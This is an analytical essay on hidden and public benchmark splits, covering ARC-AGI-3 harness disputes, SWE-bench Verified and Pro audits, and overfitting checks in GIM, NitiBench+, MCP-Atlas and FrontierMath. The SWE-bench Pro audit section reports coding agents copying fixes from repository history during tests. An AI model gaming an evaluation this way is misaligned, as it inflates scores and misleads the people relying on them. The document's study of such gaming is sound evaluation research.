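Under the official harness, the public and semi-private scores differ by 5.6 points, while changing the harness on the public games shifts the score by up to 86 points. Most of the gap of about 91 points between Rodionov's public score and the official semi-private score could therefore be due to the harness rather than overfitting.

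The high public scores may still include some overfitting. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games had become public, so its training data could include them. Rodionov mentions this and, since he had no access to the hidden games, concludes only that his agents have exhausted the public set. The same caution applies to the foundation's community leaderboard, where ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the public games and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, are self-reported.

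### Harnesses built on three games

Before the launch, the foundation had tested whether a harness that works on public games also works on new ones. It gave researchers access to only three games while they built general harnesses, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, in which the other 22 games served as a hidden set for these researchers.

A team at Duke University built one of the harnesses. The games produce far more data than fits in a model's context window, so the Duke harness lets the model write Python code to search its own history. With the harness, the model solved all three games the team had seen, using about as many actions as people take.

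In tests on the full public set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that specially engineered harnesses work on games the harness makers have seen but not on others.

This example doesn't show that. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names as targets for the harness builders. Taken at face value, the Duke harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another. The average over the 22 other games would be a much better measure of how well it generalizes, but the paper doesn't report one. The test does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, since it could hardly have scored 97.1% otherwise.

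The foundation initially kept all harnesses off its official leaderboard. One objection is that a hidden test already penalises overfitting, because a harness whose instructions suit only the public games will fail on the hidden ones. On this view, the foundation could allow any harness and judge it by its results on the hidden games.

The objection holds for what the foundation calls task-specific overfitting, where developers fit a system to particular public games, but not for domain-specific overfitting, where they fit it to ARC-AGI-3 as a whole. For example, developers might write instructions into a harness for the model to expect several levels, test each key first and look for a winning condition. These instructions would help on hidden games too, but only because a person had already worked out what the games are like.

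Similarly, *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The foundation verified the result but considers such harnesses domain-specific. Hidden tasks therefore did not filter the harness out.

The disagreement is about what the score should measure. For a company that wants the best system for a known type of task, a harness that works on hidden examples is a real improvement. The foundation wants to know how a general model copes with something its makers didn't prepare it for, which a hidden set alone can't show. It compares the model to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

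Later competition results suggest that code-writing harnesses can generalize beyond the public games. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize of the 2026 competition with a small open model that writes and runs Python, which ARC Prize (2026) compares to the Duke harness. By December, Tufa Labs had won the whole competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. If the final entry worked the same way, the approach succeeded on games its developers had never seen. Competition entries may be as specialized as their developers like, so the foundation's question remains unanswered.

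### OpenAI's dispute over the official harness

Testing a model on a game that takes hundreds of moves requires a harness, because some program has to pass the grids to the model and determine what it remembers. The foundation's official harness used a short prompt with no advice about the games and carried each of the model's replies over to the next turn. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) notes that the best verified score by the end of June was still only 1.5%, for Opus 4.8.

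When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July, OpenAI objected that the program had held the model back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames two features. A report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), gives the details:

- **Discarded reasoning.** The program threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past actions and short notes, but had to work out the game again each turn.
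- **Lost history.** Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the program deleted the oldest messages, so the model forgot its early moves and what they had revealed.

OpenAI wrote its own version, which kept the reasoning and compressed long histories. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

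The starting figure of 13.3% matches the model's public score, which means that OpenAI measured the improvement on the public games. The two settings roughly tripled that score, to 38.3%. The technology company Noqta presented the dispute as 7.8% against 38.3%, a roughly fivefold difference that reflects changes in both the harness and the set of games.

OpenAI's changes contain no advice about the games, and they work for any long task, so they don't fit the foundation's description of domain-specific overfitting. But a company that chooses its harness by trying it on the public games may pick settings that happen to suit those games, so the hidden games remain the better test.

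### GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games

The foundation ran that test with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It now reports ARC-AGI-3 results separately for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and compressing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games.

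| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

Runs with more reasoning cost less because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game. All eight runs went over the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.

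The harness's large effect was therefore not confined to the public games. The model and the 55 games were the same under both harnesses, yet the Provider Adapter added 36 to 60 points. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's reasoning setting turned off.

Neither harness gives the one correct score. The Standard harness tests all companies' models the same way, but may disadvantage a model designed to keep its reasoning. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers would use the model, but comparisons between companies then depend on the quality of their software as well as their models.

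Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin, whose own publication had printed the comparison, explains that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness.

That is still a very large improvement, so the title of Constantin's article goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it the same two kinds of help. Those games may differ in difficulty from the semi-private ones, but that is unlikely to explain the remaining 60 points.

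The semi-private scores don't show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on games of this type. The unrepresentative public set makes such training harder, but a company can invent games with many different mechanics, just as it can invent grid puzzles. The foundation found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand. Either an ability to learn new games quickly or extensive practice on similar ones would explain both findings.

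In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, according to Faisal. The semi-private games can no longer distinguish between the strongest models when each uses its own company's harness.

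## SWE-bench: from a verified subset to separate hidden repositories

The ARC Prize Foundation writes new games and can keep them hidden. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repair, takes its tasks from open-source projects whose bug reports and fixes were already on the web, so its makers couldn't hide the answers.

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on GitHub. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request, a change to the code that came with new tests. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second already passes and should still pass after the edit, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves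 the task only if every test passes.

The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Anyone can download the tests and the developers' own fixes, so SWE-bench has no hidden set in the sense used for the other benchmarks here.

### Lite for cost, Verified for quality

Running an agent on all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks is expensive, so SWE-bench Lite provides a smaller set, with 300 tasks for testing and 23 for development. It excludes issues with images, links or fewer than 40 words, and tasks whose tests check the wording of error messages. It also excludes every task whose original fix touched more than one file, created or deleted a file, or changed the code in more than three places. Its tasks are a sample of those that remained.

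SWE-bench Verified addressed a different problem, which was that some tasks were unfair. *OpenAI's Introducing SWE-bench Verified (2024)* describes a task where the agent had to make a program respect a setting the program had been ignoring. The tests instead required a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI built Verified with SWE-bench's makers in three steps:

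1. They hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution.
2. They discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or if a developer had flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks.
3. From the remaining tasks, about 540, they kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, and filled the other places at random to reach 500.

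### Why neither subset estimates the full score

Some of the methods described earlier choose a small subset of software tasks to predict the full score. Lite and Verified were not designed for prediction, and scores on both are much higher than on the full benchmark. In August 2024, the best agents scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, a gap much larger than the standard error of about 2 points for Verified's 500 tasks.

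SWE-bench Lite keeps only small, single-file fixes, which favours easy tasks, although the SWE-bench website describes it as preserving the difficulty spectrum of the original. OpenAI found that agents did no better on Lite than on the full benchmark when it compared tasks of similar difficulty, so Lite's higher scores came from its larger share of easy tasks.

Verified also has an easier mix of tasks than the full benchmark, even though the last step favored long ones. Tasks that take more than an hour make up 22% of the full benchmark but only 9% of Verified (45 tasks). The review caused this shift, because only about 12% of the long tasks passed it, compared with 37% of the shorter ones.

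This shift explains little of the rise in GPT-4o's score. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks, reducing their share from 22% to 9% would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%. OpenAI also found that agents did better on Verified within each difficulty category, as expected if the review removed tasks that nobody could solve fairly. The two scores imply that GPT-4o solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, so some of them were solvable. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict.

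### OpenAI stops using Verified

By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

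They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks or 16% of Verified. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of Verified's tasks were faulty. The faults were of three kinds:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the audited tasks) require details that the issue doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
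- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for additional features. One pull request fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the task describes only one of them and the tests cover all three.
- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

OpenAI also checked whether the tasks had appeared in models' training data. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details, and it could change its approach after each answer. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details itself.

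All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the issue's description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. GPT-5.2 got a short hint about a login function and named the right file, function and new condition, including a check on the password that the hint hadn't mentioned.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, where an agent attempting the task would see them anyway. The example shows that Opus 4.5 had trained on the project's code, but not that it had seen the solution. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the test establishes that exposure happened without measuring how much it raised scores.

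### Faulty tests, exposure and tuning

Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve tasks honestly. The coding-tool company Morph lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though no model could score above 84% if the 82 faulty tasks were impossible. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

Exposure could explain this, because a model that has memorized the project's later code can supply the names and features that the tests require. OpenAI saw an example of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, a web framework. The faulty tests thus increase the advantage of exposed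 models. Some of the 82 tasks may also be less difficult than the reviewers thought, since a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code.

Tuning is a separate explanation, and neither part of OpenAI's investigation tested for it. Developers have used Verified to choose among models and harnesses since 2024. At 80% accuracy, a score on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so picking the best of 20 equally good variants would raise the reported score by at most about 3.3 points.

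The tasks left out of Verified could help measure this. OpenAI's developers never reviewed 595 of the original tasks, and about 190 of them would pass the same review. Those 190 come from the same projects as the Verified tasks and have been public for just as long, so models should have had similar exposure to the underlying code. If a model scored much higher on Verified than on those 190, the likely causes would be tuning to Verified or training on copies of it.

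### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, divided into three parts so that no project appears in more than one.

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
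| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects with copyleft licences | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Scores only |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. The deterrent is only legal, since the code remains on the web. The commercial part is much better protected, but it is only semi-private because Scale tests other companies' models on it.

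Pro's tasks are larger than Verified's. The original fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two changed lines. To avoid unfair tests, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's score on the public part fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

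### Scores on the public and commercial parts

Comparing the two parts requires runs with the same harness and budget, but many published pairs of scores don't share them. Morph's table lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public part, from a run with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, and at 9.1% on the commercial part. According to a copy of Scale's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the paper's original runs had a limit of $2 and 50 turns per task. Under those limits, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public part, so 25 points of the apparent 34-point drop came from the difference in conditions.

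The table below includes only pairs of public and commercial scores obtained under similar conditions. The first six pairs come from the original runs by Deng and colleagues. The other four come from runs that used a newer harness, mini-swe-agent, on both parts. Their public scores are from *Scale Labs' SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and their commercial scores are from Morph's copy of the separate commercial leaderboard. As in the earlier tables, the shift in z would be about equal for all models if the commercial tasks were uniformly harder.

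| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | Shift in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
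| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

Every model did worse on the commercial part, and six of the ten gaps exceed two standard errors. Scale Labs concludes that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalize.

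The drop doesn't show that exposure inflated the public scores, because the two parts also contain different kinds of software. Startups' business applications may have less documentation than established open-source projects, or unusual internal conventions, and a model that had seen neither kind in training could still do worse on them. The shifts in z average 0.26, and for most models the shift has a standard error of about 0.1. The shifts vary about as much as sampling error alone would produce, so the whole table could be explained by a uniform difference in difficulty, or by exposure that helped all the models about equally.

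The small number of projects also adds uncertainty. Deng and colleagues found that in some projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. If a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, chance in which 11 and 18 projects Scale chose gives the gap an extra standard error of about 6 points. This error affects all the models in the same direction, so testing more models doesn't reduce it.

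The commercial score is probably the better guide for a company that wants an agent for its own private code, whatever caused the drop. But Morph's September 2026 copy of that leaderboard has no commercial scores for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a public score of 89.9% with Anthropic's own harness but no commercial score.

### What the held-out part could show

Scale built the held-out part to resemble the public part and kept it private to test for overfitting. It would split the drop into two steps:

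public − commercial = (public − held-out) + (held-out − commercial)

The first step compares similar kinds of projects. Developers can tune their systems on the public tasks, and a model can train on copies of those tasks with their rewritten issues and requirements. Neither is possible with the held-out tasks. However, the code of the held-out projects is also public, so a model may have seen the original fixes for both sets of tasks. The second step would reflect that exposure as well as the difference between open-source and startup code.

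The results of the first step would also need careful interpretation. With 731 and 858 tasks, the standard error of the gap from the tasks alone is at most 2.5 points, but dividing the benchmark by project adds about 6 points under the same assumption as before. Scale could correct for this with the usual check of running models released before Pro on both parts. A clearly larger gap for a newer model would then suggest tuning or training on the public tasks.

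Deng and colleagues reported no held-out results in 2025, and Scale Labs says it will not publish any on its public leaderboards. The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but outsiders cannot use held-out scores to check how much of that rise carries over to new tasks.

In September 2026, according to Morph, someone who had submitted a result of 570 out of 731 (78%) on the public part asked Scale not to publish it. The submitter had written seven of the solutions after earlier failures on the same tasks, which accounts for at most one percentage point of the score. But 371 of the results contained traces that matched later versions of the projects' code or their public tests, so access to the answers may have been a far bigger problem than repeated attempts.

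### Audits of Pro

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro less than five months after making it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

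The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Some faults raise scores rather than lower them. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions.

As with Verified, the best scores are hard to reconcile with tasks that are impossible to solve fairly. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Weak tests could explain at most 69 of those passes.

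Agents could also look up answers during the test, because Scale's software packages for the tasks contained each project's full version history, including the fix. Morph cites a report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, looked up answers in the history on 21 of 100 tasks. In May, the company Datacurve found the same behaviour in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but not in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The developers of mini-swe-agent closed the March report within a week, but Scale hasn't published which version it used for its leaderboard.

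An agent can copy a fix from a repository's later history even if the model never saw it in training, so this problem is separate from exposure, and keeping tasks private doesn't prevent it. If the commercial tasks also came with their history, an agent could have copied fixes there too, and its public and commercial scores would both be too high. Testers have responded in different ways. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that Epoch deletes all later history before a run. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes fixes to problems in the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro altogether.

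Scale released a second version of the public part in September 2026, with 642 validated tasks. Agents now work offline, and Scale grades their solutions in a fresh environment. OpenAI's reviewers had found at least 200 broken tasks in the old version, but the new one has only 89 fewer tasks, so Scale must have repaired many of the broken ones or disagreed with the reviewers. Scores on the 642 tasks can't be compared directly with the older commercial scores, because removing or repairing faulty tasks changes a model's score even if the model doesn't change.

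### Who can audit a private set?

OpenAI and Datacurve could find these faults because the tasks were public. Scale built the commercial and held-out parts by the same process, so they may well contain a similar share of broken tasks, but outsiders can't check this. If the share is higher in the commercial part, faulty tests could explain some of the drop in scores.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that nobody outside a company can verify its scores on internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal) without describing the tasks or how it had vetted them. The coding company Cursor likewise promotes its products with scores on its own CursorBench.

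Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", for public and private benchmarks alike. Whoever publishes a score should also publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
- what the makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains,
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

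OpenAI's 2026 audits fall short of this standard. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall findings but not the labels for individual tasks. Researchers with old results on SWE-bench Pro therefore can't remove the broken tasks and see how the ranking changes. In 2024, OpenAI had released the developers' ratings for every task they reviewed, so anyone could recalculate a score without the doubtful tasks.

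An audit trail is harder to provide for a private set. Scale could publish the share of commercial tasks that reviewers rejected, and a second score that excludes those tasks, without revealing any code. But a list of the unstated details that each test requires would give away part of the answers. Readers would also have to trust Scale's summary unless an independent auditor had access to the tasks.

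## Benchmarks that report both parts, and what hiding achieves

Scale AI publishes no results from the held-out part of SWE-bench Pro, but three other benchmarks, all from 2026, report model results on both public and hidden items. MCP-Atlas tests how well models use software tools, NitiBench+ (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) tests them on Thai law, and Meta's GIM (Patel, Rezende and McClain) tests reasoning.

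| Benchmark | Public items | Hidden items | Systems compared | Typical gap | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIM | 615 | 205 | 47 | 0.13 logits | 0.45 logits (95th percentile) |
| NitiBench+ | 498 | 500 | 13 | 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 10 | 0.16 |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 500 | 20 | About 6 percentage points | 9.6 percentage points |

The gaps are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. A logit is the unit of ability in item response theory, and GIM's whole leaderboard spans about three logits. On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical gap on NitiBench+ would be half a point.

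### Comparing each model's gap with the others

A single model's gap can have several causes. With results from many models on the same two sets of items, researchers can partly separate them. The gap of model i is

gapᵢ = s + eᵢ + uᵢ

where s is the split difference, eᵢ is the effect of exposure and tuning on that model, and uᵢ is sampling error. If the split difference affects all models alike, the average gap of models that nobody could have tuned or exposed is an estimate of s. Suppose three such models have gaps of 5, 6 and 4 points, and a new model has a gap of 13. The split difference is then about 5 points, and the other 8 come from exposure, tuning or chance.

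The subtraction also removes some of the chance. If the public items happen to be easy, they raise every model's public score, and this shared luck becomes part of s. What remains comes from items that one model solves and another doesn't. If two equally good models disagree on a share d of the items, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of

√(d/n + d/m)

where n is the number of public items and m the number of hidden ones. With 500 of each and 20% disagreement, this is 2.8 points, so two models' gaps could easily differ by five points without either model having an unfair advantage.

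The comparison can't detect exposure that inflates every model's public score equally, because the average gap rises by the same amount. Differences between the public and hidden sets may also affect some models more than others. If the hidden set contains more tasks of a kind that one company's models handle badly, those models will have unusually large gaps even if their developers never saw the public items.

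### GIM: gaps without exposure

GIM's problems need little specialist knowledge but several kinds of reasoning at once. One is a version of the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, in which added weight limits rule out the textbook solution. Another asks where a meeting described in a letter dated 1955 took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

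All 820 problems were private until the researchers tested the models, so none of the models could have trained on them. eᵢ should therefore be zero for these results, and the gaps measure the other two terms. Patel, Rezende and McClain estimated each model's ability separately from the public and private problems, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate configuration. Across 47 configurations of 22 models, the two estimates correlated at about 0.97.

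The correlation alone doesn't show that the two parts are equally hard, because it would be just as high if every model scored half a logit lower on the private problems. The gaps between each model's two scores are better evidence. Their median size was 0.13 logits, regardless of direction, and the researchers found no systematic advantage on the public problems.

Patel and colleagues plan to review any future GIM result whose gap exceeds two standard errors. The 95% intervals around most ability estimates are about ±0.05 logits. If precision depends only on the number of problems, the standard error of a gap is about 0.06 logits, and the threshold for review would be about 0.12. More than half of the 47 configurations exceeded that threshold, although none had seen the problems.

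The published intervals are probably too narrow. Five language models judge each answer, and the standard error formula treats their scores as independent, but the scores have an average correlation of 0.92 with one another.

A safer limit would be about 0.45 logits, since 95% of the 47 observed gaps were below that. This would catch only large effects. Several models gain 0.6 to 0.9 logits when they switch from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort, so exposure that raised a score by half as much could go unnoticed.

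Outsiders also can't use the comparison to check Meta's own models. Meta's Muse Spark is on the leaderboard, and Meta researchers hold the private problems. If a company could tune its models on both parts, there might be no gap between their public and private scores.

### NitiBench+: two splits drawn by the same recipe

Akarajaradwong and colleagues divided their 1,670 items into three parts. They drew the hidden test first, balancing it by area of law and by how much the relevant statutes had changed since the court's decision. They then drew the public validation split from the remaining items in the same way, leaving out any item that shared a question with the test. The last 672 items are a reserve that will replace the hidden test if it leaks.

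Thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered the questions in both splits from memory, with a search tool, and with the statutes that the court had cited. In each setting, a model's scores on the two splits differed by 0.05 on average, and the model rankings on the two splits had a correlation of at least 0.97.

Ten of the 13 models scored higher on the validation split when they answered from memory. The average gap was 0.05 in favour of that split, and every model's gap was within 0.07 of this average. When the models received the statutes, the average gap disappeared, but the three strongest models scored 0.08 to 0.11 lower on the validation split, while most of the others scored slightly higher. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that the gap between splits can depend on both whether a model receives the statutes and how strong it is.

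Some of the agreement may be luck. If scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, random splits of this size would produce gaps with a standard error of about 0.16. Balancing the splits reduces this error. All 13 models share the same split, so any remaining luck affects them all, and their small gaps are not 13 independent signs of agreement.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues state that a new model whose validation score is far ahead of its test score "has seen the validation split". Tuning on that split could also produce such a gap. The comparison models are also much weaker than the leaders. The best scores 4.93 on the hidden test with the search tool, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 7.78. A few results for strong models known not to have seen the validation split would make the check more reliable at the top of the leaderboard.

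### MCP-Atlas: gaps that cluster by company

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that require models to gather information from real online services. In one, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising and the date of a company's most successful advertising campaign. The model must find the right tools among many irrelevant ones. A language model then compares the answer with a list of facts, and the answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit.

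Scale AI randomly split the tasks in half. The table groups 19 of the 20 models by company. It omits Meta's only entry and includes Kimi K2.5 among the three open-weight models. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Developer | Models | Average gap | Average gap of the other models | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 8.4 | 4.7 | +3.7 |
| Google | 4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | −0.8 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | −1.6 |
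| Open-weight models | 3 | 3.8 | 6.3 | −2.5 |

The average gap over all 19 models is about 6 points, which is large for a random split. For a model that passes 65% of the tasks, the gap from such a split has a standard error of 3 points. If all the models passed and failed the same tasks, a shared gap of 6 points would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The models differ in which tasks they pass, so some of the chance variation averages out and the true probability is lower. The two halves may therefore differ for some reason other than chance. For example, Scale may have repaired faults that users reported in the public tasks.

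OpenAI's models exceed the average of the others by 3.7 points. How unusual this is depends on how often models succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the correlation between two models' results is 0.6 within a company and 0.5 otherwise, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which makes it about two and a half standard errors. But OpenAI draws attention only because its gap is the largest of the four groups, and at least one group would show a difference this large by chance roughly one time in twenty-five.

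Training on the public tasks probably doesn't explain OpenAI's larger gap. All six of its models have gaps between 7.0 and 9.6 points. One of them, o3 Pro, came out in June 2025, almost certainly before the public tasks were available. If training on those tasks had caused the gap, o3 Pro should have a much smaller one than the newer GPT-5.5.

The private half may instead contain more tasks of a kind that OpenAI's models handle badly. One known weakness of some models, answering from memory without calling any tool, doesn't fit this explanation. It accounts for 40% of o3 Pro's failures but only 3% of GPT-5.4's, and GPT-5.4 also has a gap of at least 7 points. The gap could also come from the software that connects each model to the tools, which differs between companies and may work better with some tasks than others.

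*MCP-Atlas* doesn't call the pattern contamination, because it tests few models and the groups are uneven in size. It also notes that the gap doesn't follow overall ability. The natural next step would be to compare the tasks on which OpenAI's models do unusually well or badly.

### FrontierMath: problems withheld from the funder

The comparison is easier to interpret when only one company has had access to the answers. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, comes close to this. OpenAI paid for the original set of about 300 problems and has access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 50 to check whether this access gave OpenAI's models an advantage.

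Other companies' models can serve as a control group. If the withheld problems are harder, all models should do worse on them. If only OpenAI's models do worse, OpenAI's access to the other problems is a more likely explanation.

The withheld set is small, however. For a model that solves half of the problems, the gap between its scores on 250 ordinary and 50 withheld problems has a standard error of about 8 points. Comparing the model with an equally good one from another company helps only a little. If the two disagree on 20% of the problems, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of about 7 points. A 5-point advantage from access to the solutions would be very hard to detect in a single pair of models.

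### Private benchmarks saturate too

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) finds that benchmarks with private test data saturate as fast as public ones.

Saturation is different from overfitting. A model that scores 95% on both the public and hidden parts has saturated the benchmark but shows no sign of overfitting. If it instead scores 70% on an equally hard hidden part, it has probably overfitted, and the hidden part is far from saturated. Models can saturate a hidden test by getting better at the task, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games.

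Hiding a test would delay saturation only if public scores were rising largely because of exposure or tuning. The finding suggests that, on most benchmarks, scores rise more because models really improve. This agrees with the GSM1k results, in which the leading models did about as well on new school mathematics problems as on the public ones.

The evidence is indirect because nobody randomly assigned the benchmarks to be public or private. Makers may be more likely to hide a test they expect companies to target. Some private tests may have leaked through APIs, or developers may have trained on large numbers of similar problems. Each of these could make private benchmarks saturate faster and obscure a real benefit of secrecy. But a benchmark maker who wants a test to last needs to make the problems harder as well as keep them hidden.

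### Can hiding a test change what developers work on?

Hiding the items might also affect what developers try to improve. Truong and colleagues draw on economic models in which one party rewards another for performance. In one, a worker has two tasks and isn't told how much each will count. A cautious worker then puts effort into both, whereas one who knew could concentrate on the task that pays better. By analogy, a company that doesn't know exactly what a benchmark rewards may improve its model more broadly.

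*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this idea in a simulation. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of users over 40 monthly rounds. Each company's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently. The companies see the scores and decide where to invest. Language models make these decisions in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

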